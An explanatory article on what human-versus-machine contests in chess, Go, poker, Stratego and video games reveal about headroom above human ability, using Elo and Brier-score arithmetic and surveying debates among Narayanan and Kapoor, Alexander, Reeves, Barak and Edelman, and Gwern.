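# Human limits in games as evidence about limits of machine capability

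## What contests between people and machines are taken to show

Computer programs now play chess, Go and many other games better than any person. A machine first beat the human chess champion in 1997, and chess programs have kept improving since. Games make it easy to compare people with machines because both sides play under the same rules, each game ends in a clear result, and decades of tournaments have shown how well the best people play. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) therefore use games as evidence about whether human ability marks a limit for machines on other tasks.

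Daniel Reeves openly relies on the argument in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, treating chess, mathematics and programming as early signs of how machines will do in most areas. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, wants to see first whether forecasting follows the pattern of chess and Go. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In his 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan still called the essay's framework correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

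### Four claims

The argument from games bundles four claims together, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the next.

- Headroom: people fall short of the best possible performance on the task.
- Reach: developers can train machines into that room, above the best people.
- Closure: people cannot make up the difference, whether by study, by numbers or with a machine's help.
- Consequence: the difference decides outcomes outside the game.

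Perfect play is the best possible performance in a game. In chess and noughts and crosses, players can see the whole position and chance plays no part, so every position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play their best from there. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens this result. Where players hide their cards or choose at the same moment, perfect play has a more modest meaning. It is the strategy with the highest average result that a player can guarantee against any opponent. In rock paper scissors, that strategy is to pick at random, with each option equally likely. Someone who plays this way breaks even on average against everybody, including a weak opponent whose habits a better player would exploit.

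Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible. The capability gap is the difference in measured performance between the best machine and the best people on the same task. Organisers can measure the capability gap by arranging games, but headroom mostly has to be inferred, because nobody knows what perfect play looks like from the opening position in chess or full-size Go.

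Most of the machines in these contests are engines, programs built to play one game or a few games, such as Stockfish in chess and KataGo in Go. Some engines learn by self-play, which means they improve by playing against copies of themselves. An engine's record shows what a program built for the game can do. Developers train general-purpose models, such as large language models, for many tasks, and applying an engine's results to them requires separate evidence.

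### Two games in which nobody can do better

Noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, is small enough to work out by hand. The game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so an adult who knows it need never lose, and even the most powerful computer can only draw against them. The game therefore has no headroom for a machine to play better than the best people. A program can beat a small child, but that shows only that the child has more to learn, so the capability gap has to be a comparison with the best people.

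Candy Land is a children's board game in which players draw cards and move their pieces as the cards dictate, with no decisions to make. Reeves uses it as an example in AGI Friday, adding in a footnote that nobody can be better than anybody else at it because it involves no skill. A machine's failure to dominate Candy Land is therefore not evidence of a limit on what machines can do. Reeves thinks forecasting is largely like this, and so a poor test of what AI will do elsewhere.

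Irreducible error is the error that remains for any predictor, however able, because the outcome is partly random or the information does not exist. A person guessing who will win at Candy Land is already predicting as well as possible, but will still often be wrong. Performance at the limit can therefore be perfect, as in noughts and crosses, or look mediocre.

Most games that people take seriously involve both skill and luck, and more of one does not necessarily mean less of the other. In *Ludometrics*, a statistical study of luck in games, Gilbert and Wells (2018) present a grid from an earlier book on game design. Noughts and crosses is low in both skill and luck, slot machines are high in luck only, chess is high in skill only, and poker is high in both. Poker is awkward for comparing people and machines because there is a great deal to learn, but a single hand provides very little evidence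 of who has learned it.

### A lead is a lower bound

The central inference needs only a little algebra. Let H be the best human performance on a task, M the best machine's performance and P the best performance possible, all on one scale. Headroom is P − H and the machine's lead is M − H. Nothing can exceed P, so whenever the machine is ahead,

P − H ≥ M − H > 0.

People fall short of perfect play by at least as much as the machine outplays them. This is true even if the machine plays imperfectly and nobody understands how it plays.

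If the machine loses or only draws level, M − H is negative or zero, and the inequality shows only that people do not exceed the best possible play, which everyone already knew. People may be at the limit, as in noughts and crosses, or the machine may just be weak. In 1990 no program had ever won a match against the world champion, but the programs were bad, so this did not show that the champion was close to the limit of chess. The rules have not changed since then, so perfect play was exactly as good in 1990 as it is today.

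In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander applies this inference to chess. He says an engine can now start about 2.4 pawns down against a top player and hold its own, so top human play must be at least 2.4 pawns short of the optimum. When machines first overtook people, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put the human back in front. This lower bound rose because engines improved, not because people got worse, and it may rise again. Alexander rounds the figure up to three pawns because he sees no sign of a plateau, but that is a guess about the limit, which the lower bound doesn't support.

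A machine's win rate against people is a poor guide to how far people are from perfect play. Astral Codex Ten points out that if the best people were 99% of the way there and the machine 99.9%, the machine might still win every game. It could also win every game if the gap in quality of play were very large.

Gilbert and Wells describe another way to picture this, also from the game-design book. Players are arranged in a chain so that each would win at least 60% of games against the next, and the measure is how long a chain the game allows. Chess might allow a chain of 10 to 15 players, and Yahtzee, a dice game, two or three. Gilbert and Wells stress that the count depends on who is in the population. A chain of people has to stop at the champion. Adding an engine ahead of the champion lengthens the chain by one or more links without any change to the game, and nobody can tell from the chain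 how many further links are possible.

Conclusions drawn from a contest also depend on its conditions. When games are played against the clock, a machine's lead is over people who are short of time, and Narayanan and Kapoor identify speed as the human limitation that lets machines dominate chess. A lead in a six-game match may be partly luck.

### How large is a lead?

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number set so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

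expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

FIDE, the international chess federation, uses printed tables, and an older edition of its handbook gives this formula as a close approximation to them. The last column below comes from the tables that FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024.

| D | 10^(−D/400) | Expected score by the formula | FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.316 | 1/1.316 = 0.76 | 0.76 |
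| 400 | 0.1 | 1/1.1 = 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 1/1.01 = 0.99 | 1.0 |

An expected score is an average, so different mixtures of results can produce the same one. A score of 0.75 may mean three wins and one loss in every four games, or equal numbers of wins and draws with no losses. Expected scores fit real games well but not exactly. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* found that the stronger side scored 88.2% in 836 games between players exactly 400 points apart.

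Elo ratings are purely relative because they come from results among players who meet one another. FIDE calls the scale arbitrary, and no point on it represents perfect play. Subtracting the champion's FIDE rating from a rating that an engine earned against other engines does not by itself give the difference in their strength, because the two ratings come from separate pools of players.

The rating scale also cannot measure the gap between two players when one wins every game. FIDE's regulations call the rating difference for a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and enter 800 as a notional value. Winning 20 games out of 20 shows that a player has a large lead, but not how large. Distinguishing a lead of 800 points from one of 1,200 takes hundreds of games or a handicap, an advantage given to the weaker side at the start.

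Luck shrinks rating differences, so a machine could play a game with a lot of chance flawlessly and seem barely ahead. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) describes a measure by Öchsler, Dürsch and Lambrecht, by which poker involves about as much skill as chess would if a coin flip replaced 75% of the results. A chess player with a 400-point advantage has an expected score of 0.91. With the coin flips, that score would drop to 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.60, which corresponds to a rating difference of only 72 points. Even a player who won every game not decided by the coin would score 0.625, equivalent to an 89-point advantage.

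A small measured lead can mean that the people are nearly as skilled as the machine, or that skill has little effect on the game's results. Playing many games helps to distinguish the two. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* estimates that a poker player one standard deviation better than the opponent has a 75% chance of having won more games after about a hundred. Room for greater skill in poker hardly matters to someone who plays once, but over a year of play it may decide who goes broke.

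### Chess, claim by claim

The machines' lead in chess is enough to show that the game has headroom beyond human play, by the inequality above. That headroom also existed before 1997, although no machine had reached it, so headroom can exist indefinitely without any machine reaching it.

A task can leave plenty of room for machines to outperform people, yet they may do so only slowly or after causing great harm. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* recounts how the company DeepMind revealed the program AlphaZero in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games and defeated Stockfish, then the leading engine, after less than 24 hours of training spread over many processors. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it needed little more than a description of the game and enough computing power. They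 contrast this with self-driving cars, where a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving took over two decades because mistakes on a road hurt people.

A machine could have reach without closure. For example, a new program might beat every grandmaster with one strange opening, and the grandmasters might find the refutation within a month. Nothing like that has happened in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have every reason to minimize the gap between people and machines, grant that a person who decides with a machine's advice can hardly do better at chess than defer to the machine. They would add that the machine should be compared with people who can use it, and that anyone can match an engine by copying its moves. But closure in chess is a claim about what people can add by their own thinking, and that claim looks strong.

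How much a machine's superior skill affects the world is a separate question. Chess engines have been unbeatable for years, and people still hold tournaments among themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment, and that greater capability need not bring it. The essay with the AlphaZero story draws a similar lesson from chess programs, that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". Reeves disagrees, arguing in AGI Friday that an AI confined to the internet could hire human labour just as any business does. Chess cannot settle this disagreement, because its rules already give each player pieces to command, a turn to move and an opponent who has to accept the result.

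## Theoretical arguments about how close people are to the limit

A machine's win at chess proves that it is possible to play chess better than people do, but it doesn't prove the same of diplomacy or medicine. In fields where no machine has a clear lead, writers rely on theoretical arguments about what limits people and how much of an outcome anyone could foresee or control.

### Why chess might be an exception

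In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can do far more because they have better knowledge and tools. They therefore compare machines with people who can use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor then attribute the advantage of chess engines to speed. An engine can work through far more lines of play than a person can in the same time, and they accept this as a real human weakness. But they say speed is irrelevant in most areas, because most work needs neither fast reactions nor fast calculation. Where work does need speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part, and people keep control of the whole system.

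Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a machine that thinks better than people, not just faster, would have little room to outperform them at many tasks because of irreducible error. Chance influences the outcome so much that nobody could do very well, and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that the prediction is imprecise, because they don't know how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration, like saying 80% about things that happen 70% of the time.

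This argument leaves out tasks where people are in no hurry and chance plays little part, but they may still do badly because nobody has found a good method. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens's 2026 reply to the essay, gives predicting protein structures and proving theorems as examples.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his essay with Kapoor, Narayanan divides human limits into computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and knowledge limits (medical research), and concludes that most tasks are not like chess. A faster machine can get past a computational limit. An intrinsic limit belongs to the task itself. Once a letter makes its writer's meaning clear, there may be little left to improve. A knowledge limit applies when nobody yet knows something, such as which drug works, and finding out takes trials on patients. The essay treats the social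 cost of such experiments as a hard limit on how fast anyone, including AI, can learn.

Limits on knowledge slow progress, but they don't show that there is little room for improvement. Better treatments than doctors have now almost certainly exist. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and his colleagues, also questions how firm the limit is. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, while self-driving cars took decades. The paper concludes that the cars learned too little from each mile, and it sees no reason why machines should never learn more than people from the same experience. A machine that learned faster than a teenager would be stronger evidence for this than the example of self-driving cars, which shows that machines have learned slowly. Even a very fast learner would also have to wait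 for patients to respond to a drug.

### How much does speed explain?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that most areas do not require high-speed calculation. But even where speed is not required, it matters if a faster search would improve the result. People played chess well for centuries with judgement and modest calculation, but programs that calculated much faster eventually began to beat them. Similarly, a chemist may have months to find a useful molecule and still do better by checking a million candidates than a hundred. Speed therefore matters in more areas than Narayanan and Kapoor allow.

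Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, places chess between arithmetic and judgement. The processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Chess engines do not have so large a lead over people. Newman says this is because human brains are reasonably good at recognising strategic patterns but bad at exploring thousands of separate lines.

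He adds that fast calculation alone was not enough for computers to truly outclass people, and that Stockfish now also uses neural networks, which supply something like judgement. But engines already had a large lead without them. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives a 2016 rating of 3358 for the engine Komodo, which did not yet use a neural network, and a peak of 2882 for the champion Magnus Carlsen. The ratings come from separate pools, so the difference is only a rough guide, but fast search combined with evaluation rules written by programmers seems to have been enough to leave the best people well behind. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of chess therefore holds up fairly well, though their claim that other tasks are different needs separate evidence.

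### How irreducible error compresses a gap

Forecasting is the clearest example of how chance can hide a difference in ability. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an event has a true probability p, and a forecaster gives it probability f. With probability p the event happens and the forecaster scores (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the forecaster scores f². The expected score is therefore

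p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and (f − p)² is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. The table compares a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who always says 50%.

| True probability p | Best possible expected score, p(1 − p) | Always saying 50% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
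| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

When an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who knows the exact odds scores only 0.01 better on average than someone who always answers 50%. Luck makes such a small difference hard to detect. On each question, the better forecaster gains 0.09 on the other if the event happens and loses 0.11 if it doesn't, so the expected advantage reaches twice its standard error only after nearly 400 independent questions.

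A small difference in score can still be worth a lot. If a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 when an event happens, someone who knows the true probability is 60% can expect a 20% return from buying it, while someone who always says 50% sees no reason to buy.

The formula also takes p as given, and much of the disagreement is about what p should be. Suppose a forecaster knows only that candidates of a certain kind win 60% of their elections. The best possible expected score is 0.24. If better polling then sorts these candidates into two equal groups, with 90% and 30% chances of winning, the best possible expected score falls to 0.15, the average of 0.09 and 0.21. The score falls because the forecaster knows more about the elections, which are no less random than before. oliviahelens similarly doubts that people can tell how random the world is from their position of lesser understanding.

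Narayanan and Kapoor accepted part of this in a later post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say that the irreducible error of forecasting is not fixed, because better data and training can lower it, and that AI may help with both. But they claim that forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure, so massive computation does not give machines the decisive advantage it gives them in chess. In their view, trained teams with simple tools can therefore extract almost all the useful information from the available data.

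This version is more plausible than a permanent limit at today's scores, but harder to test. If a machine beats a team of people by finding a better source of data, Narayanan and Kapoor could say the team would have matched it with the same data. A fair test requires deciding beforehand what information and tools each side may use.

### Why would the limit be at human level?

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project agree that some error is irreducible, but they object to placing the limit at current human performance. In their view there is no single human level, because the best person in a village is usually worse than the best in a city, who is worse than the best in the world, and better methods raise the record further. They suggest that observers would have taken professional pundits as the upper limit before Philip Tetlock began studying forecasting in the 1980s, then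 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), and after that teams of superforecasters.

This history is a good reason to doubt any claim that the current record is final, but it is little evidence of how much room is left. A record can keep improving forever by smaller and smaller amounts without passing a nearby limit. If the best Brier score fell from 0.20 to 0.19, then to 0.185, and each later gain was half the one before, it would never drop below 0.18. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that forecasting is more likely to be near its limit than, say, energy generation.

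Alexander and his colleagues also argue that it would be a coincidence if evolution had enabled people to get the best possible Brier score, since our ancestors on the African savanna faced no particular pressure to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that this misses their point, since they never claimed that someone from the savanna could predict elections. They expect human performance to improve with tools and think the history of forecasting supports their view.

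Their reply answers the argument from biology. But training, polling and statistical tools have improved forecasting step by step, and it would still be a surprising coincidence if the latest step had brought people almost to the limit. Newman takes a similar view of scientific research. He finds it coherent to suppose that people are near a universal limit on how cleverly anyone can run a research programme, but sees no evidence that they are. Anyone who claims that machines can go much further also needs evidence, because a lack of evidence for a nearby limit doesn't show that they can.

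### A person with a machine

Narayanan and Kapoor's broadest claim is that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with the help of AI. oliviahelens objects that this is roughly true by construction, because any improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the person who uses it.

The objection is correct about the definition. As with chess engines, a person can always copy the machine's answer, so what matters is how much the person adds. oliviahelens also points out that machines can use tools, and so can take over the ability that Narayanan and Kapoor think makes human intelligence special.

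But the objection does not defeat Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction, which compares AI with trained people who have "simple automated tools". A machine could beat such a team, so the prediction could turn out to be false as long as "simple" keeps a fixed meaning. If the tools may include the latest AI, this prediction also becomes true by definition.

### Which tasks are like chess?

Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that forecasting leaves little room for skill. In AGI Friday, he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. A game between two top sports teams is roughly a coin flip, and he doubts that even a superintelligence could do much better than giving the higher-ranked team a 60% chance. He and his co-authors once compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on American football, baseball and Hollywood box-office revenue,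 and found that the markets did only very slightly better.

That study supports Reeves's view of sport better than his view of forecasting in general. Leagues try to match teams closely, which keeps many probabilities near 50%, where skill can do little to improve a Brier score. Forecasters may have more information left to find on other questions. Markets, polls and simple models might also produce similar forecasts because they all leave out the same thing. Reeves expects forecasting programs to become slightly better than people, and limits his argument to the next couple of years. He says it may not hold for an actual superintelligence.

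He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether chess or forecasting is the exception, and neither side has counted how many tasks resemble each. A count would need a list of tasks and a way of weighting them, and the result might depend heavily on both. Even someone who accepts everything the two sides say about chess and forecasting can only guess about other tasks.

### Skill over long horizons

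Even if machines become much better than people at many tasks, they would not necessarily be much better at running a company or a country. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that greater skill helps less as plans reach further into the future.

Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals, whose results people can check fairly soon, from long-term goals such as a strategy for the next decade. Winning a chess game and designing a bridge are both short-term goals in this sense. In weather forecasting, a sophisticated model easily beats a simple one for tomorrow, but its advantage shrinks for later dates until neither does better than the historical average. Barak and Edelman expect a similar pattern in business and politics because so many people interact in them unpredictably.

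Barak and Edelman therefore compare a firm that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to one that consists entirely of AI. The human executive can ask an adviser to explain how a decision would increase revenue or market share. The AI executive might follow a strategy that nobody can check in advance, like a chess sacrifice whose only justification is a huge tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would bring much advantage in a chaotic world, or that boards would trust them.

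They also doubt that success in games carries over to tasks such as running a company. A chess program has a limited set of legal moves, and its trainers can return to the same position and try another move, but a company cannot rerun last year to test a different decision. Learning also becomes harder if the reward comes only at the end, because few attempts may get that far. If each step has a 1% chance of reaching a dead end, about 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 survive 1,000.

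Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests as evidence about people. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and lawyers and judges averaged 0.9. Mayors averaged 0.6, members of parliament 0.7, and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85. Those executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that the ability to process information matters less in jobs with long horizons.

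The same figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Chief executives' average scores rose with company size, from 0.4 in companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 in companies with 25 to 249. If larger companies call for longer plans involving more people, ability seems to matter more there. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) offers another explanation for the gap between doctors and executives, that companies may accept a lower score in exchange for charisma. Also, no sample of people can show what an ability far outside the human range would do.

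AI Impacts accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but not that chaos eliminates it, because even finding the best rule of thumb for a chaotic system can be difficult. On this view, Barak and Edelman's argument is a reason to expect a smaller advantage, but it does not show that the advantage is close to zero. A reader commented under their essay that an AI would need only one long-term strategy that works, whereas the essay's title implies that none would.

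### Pinball and the limits of prediction

Barak and Edelman do not say how quickly chaos makes prediction fail. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates this for an idealised pinball table by finding how fast a tiny error in the ball's position grows. The ball bounces without friction between three round discs of radius R, with a gap of at least L between any two.

Let b be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of a disc, and θ the angle around the disc at which it hits. Then b = R sin θ, so a small error db in the path produces an error dθ in the angle, with

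db = R cos θ dθ.

The ball leaves the disc at an angle equal to the one at which it arrived, so the error in its direction after the bounce is 2dθ. By the time the ball has crossed a gap of length L, the error in position has grown to at least

2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Even if the ball starts only an atom's width (about 10⁻¹⁰ metres) from its intended position, the error after 12 bounces is at least 5¹² times as large, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. More intelligence doesn't help, and quantum physics rules out a much more precise start.

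People are nowhere near the limit the calculation sets. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for only about four bounces. A machine with much better instruments could predict several more, although each extra bounce would require five times the precision. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might predict better than people after eight bounces.

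He also concedes that some people are far better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that bring it back, avoiding the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* think this refutes its argument. One quotes Gwern as saying that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and are limited mainly by fatigue. The 12-bounce limit applies to predicting the path of an uncontrolled ball, so the best possible score can be far higher than that limit might suggest.

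Others in the discussion point out that fast correction can replace long-range prediction. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is chaotic and would disperse in milliseconds if left alone, yet control systems can hold it in place by reacting quickly. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a short reply to such arguments, adds that if chaos made effective planning impossible for a superintelligence, it would also make it impossible for people, who do plan effectively. Chaos theory does not settle the relevant question of how much predictable structure people have yet to find.

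However, control also requires a means of intervening. A person with a magnet could guide the ball between the discs indefinitely, but a player with only the flippers cannot touch it there. Another participant makes the same point with Go, where even an infinitely capable player, limited to legal moves, would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Much of the disagreement about consequence concerns what a machine would be able to act on.

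### Hard problems and small advantages

Another argument for modest consequences comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If each extra city on a delivery route doubled the work of finding the shortest route, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more cities. The writer Ramez Naam and others have argued from this kind of growth that AI will run into diminishing returns. In Gwern's reconstruction of the argument, the important problems are hard in this way, so a better machine solves only slightly larger ones, gains only slightly more from them and has little effect in the long run.

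Gwern rejects each step. Proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Chess and Go are hard in the sense the argument requires, yet machines beat people at both. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors in speed, so it can put two players in the same class even if one is a million times faster.

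Gwern's main objection is that small advantages can have large consequences. He calculates from their ratings that the engine Komodo has an expected score of 0.94 in a single game against Carlsen, and about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. The calculation ignores draws because it treats the expected score as a probability of winning, but it shows how a player who will probably win one game becomes almost certain to win a match.

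Repetition also weakens Barak and Edelman's argument. Over ten years, a company makes many decisions, sees some of the results and corrects its course, rather than relying on a single forecast by its chief executive. Suppose two rivals face 1,000 independent decisions, and one of them has a 52% chance of making the better choice in each. That rival has about an 89% chance of making the better choice in more than half of them, although its advantage in any one is barely noticeable. In practice, the advantage is less reliable, because decisions depend on one another and a single bad one can bankrupt the company before its advantage adds up.

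## Matches between champions and machines

A small advantage can decide a long series, and a match is the most direct way to show that the advantage exists. The best-known matches between people and machines differ so much in length, conditions and choice of opponent that their scores mean different things.

### Chess and Go

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and lost the six-game match 4–2. An improved version won the rematch in 1997 by 3½–2½. Kasparov argued that he should have been able to see Deep Blue's earlier games beforehand. IBM's team had prepared openings with him in mind, but *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a survey of contests between people and machines, reports that none of that preparation came up in the 1997 games.

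Go took almost twenty years longer. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 on even terms. A later version then beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0, a score given in ifeng's Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player of 2026, beat the engine KataGo 2–1 that July, but The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor.

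### What a short match can establish

If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost in 1997, he would have won the match. AlphaGo beat Lee by a wider margin, 4–1, but five games are very few. If two equal players never draw, each has a 6 in 32 chance, or about 19%, of winning at least four games out of five. The standard 95% confidence interval for the difference in strength is wide, running from AlphaGo being about 160 Elo points weaker than Lee to its being more than 900 points stronger.

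Longer series give a narrower range for the lead. Generals.io is an online war game in which two players spread armies over a grid and can see only the squares next to their own. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its program beat one of the two strongest human players 189–67 and the other 32–18. The program won 74% of the games in the longer series, which corresponds to a lead of about 180 rating points, with a 95% range of about 130 to 230.

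These ranges assume that every game is an independent trial with the same odds. In a real match, people tire, try new ideas and learn from defeats, so the true uncertainty is larger.

A short match is still good evidence that a machine can beat a champion under tournament conditions. Before 1997 people could reasonably doubt this about chess, and Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in a single match that year removed the doubt. But six games were too few to show whether Deep Blue was much stronger than Kasparov, slightly stronger, or a little weaker and lucky. The belief that machines are far ahead in chess is based on what engines have done since.

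### A rating gap for chess

For the present gap, writers usually turn to ratings. Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2882. If a top engine has a rating of 3600, a round figure for illustration, the difference is 718 points and

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−718/400)) = 1 / 1.016 ≈ 0.98.

Carlsen would score between one and two points in a hundred games, for instance with three draws and 97 losses. El Periódico's *Magnus Carlsen reúne tres de las cuatro coronas mundiales de ajedrez* (2026) gives his February 2026 rating as 2839. With that rating, the engine's expected score rises to 0.99.

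The calculation is less exact than it looks because the two ratings come from separate pools. The table shows how the result changes if the engine's rating is 200 points too high or too low for a comparison with people.

| True difference | Engine's expected score | Carlsen's points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 518 | 0.952 | 4.8 |
| 718 | 0.984 | 1.6 |
| 918 | 0.995 | 0.5 |

The engine wins easily in all three rows, but Carlsen's share of the points varies almost tenfold. Choosing between the rows would take a few hundred games between engines and grandmasters. Engine ratings also depend on the computer and the time limit, so a single number for "the machine" is even less meaningful.

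The outcome also depends on the kind of machine. In July 2025 Carlsen played a casual game against ChatGPT, a general-purpose model, and won without losing a piece, while ChatGPT lost all its pawns. Newer models may play much better, but at that date chess engines, not AI in general, had the lead over people.

### Poker and Stratego

Luck makes short matches even less informative, because in poker, for example, it is hard to tell skill from good cards. The program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and its successor Pluribus did the same in games with more players.

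Suppose a poker player is better than the opponent by a tenth of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Suppose also that the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of ten big blinds. After n hands the expected gain is 0.1n and the standard deviation of the total is 10√n. The better player's expected gain, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

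0.1n / (10√n) = 0.01√n.

After 1,000 hands this is only about 0.3, and the better player is still behind 38% of the time. The chance of being behind falls to 16% after 10,000 hands and to about 2% after 40,000.

A similar puzzle arose much earlier in backgammon, which uses dice. In the early 1990s IBM's program TD-Gammon played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and lost the series by one point. Canaan and colleagues describe this as very close to parity, and the result did not show which of the two was stronger.

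Stratego is a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands for a Texas hold'em player. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that in 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash played 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and came third among the ranked players, behind two people.

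*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a match between the program Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. If the players had been equal, Ataraxos would have had about a 0.03% chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. Sokota and colleagues give this figure but warn that the games were not independent.

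The conditions of this match are more informative than the probability. The organisers chose 20 games because strong Stratego play involves a lot of deliberate randomness, so competent players beat the best more often than in chess. They spread the games over three weeks to let Niemeijer rest and prepare, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They also told him that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness in one game and return to it in the next. Another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered this a large handicap for the machine. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 world championship.

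### Video games

StarCraft II is a war game in which players manage an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, five times in a row in private matches. It could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from players. For a later public match, DeepMind required a new version to move a camera around the map as people do, and MaNa won.

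The two results do not show that the camera caused the difference between them. The version was new, MaNa had already played five games against its predecessor, and luck can affect a single game. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* adds that the early wins involved only one of the game's three races, or playable sides.

DeepMind then tested AlphaStar on StarCraft II's public server, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar saw the game through a camera view, and DeepMind limited how fast it could act. The final version played 30 games with each race and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. It played from an anonymous account, so opponents did not know they were facing it and could not prepare. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did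 not measure how easily people could have exploited the program over repeated games.

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each controlling a hero with special powers. OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat a team of strong semi-professionals in 2018, lost to professionals at that year's main tournament, and beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the program won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

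That leaves a little over 40 defeats, and one team of people won ten games in a row. Such a run would have been practically impossible if every team had had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, so this team had probably found a way to beat the machine. An average over thousands of opponents can therefore hide a weakness that a few people know how to use. A champion who meets a machine for the first time may also lose to a style they could beat with practice.

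### Table tennis

Robots have recently begun to win at table tennis. Ace, a robot arm built by Sony, beat elite players in April 2025 but could not beat professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight professionals between February and April 2026 and won at least one match against seven of them. It won all its matches against Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, and Miu Hirano, who had once been fifth.

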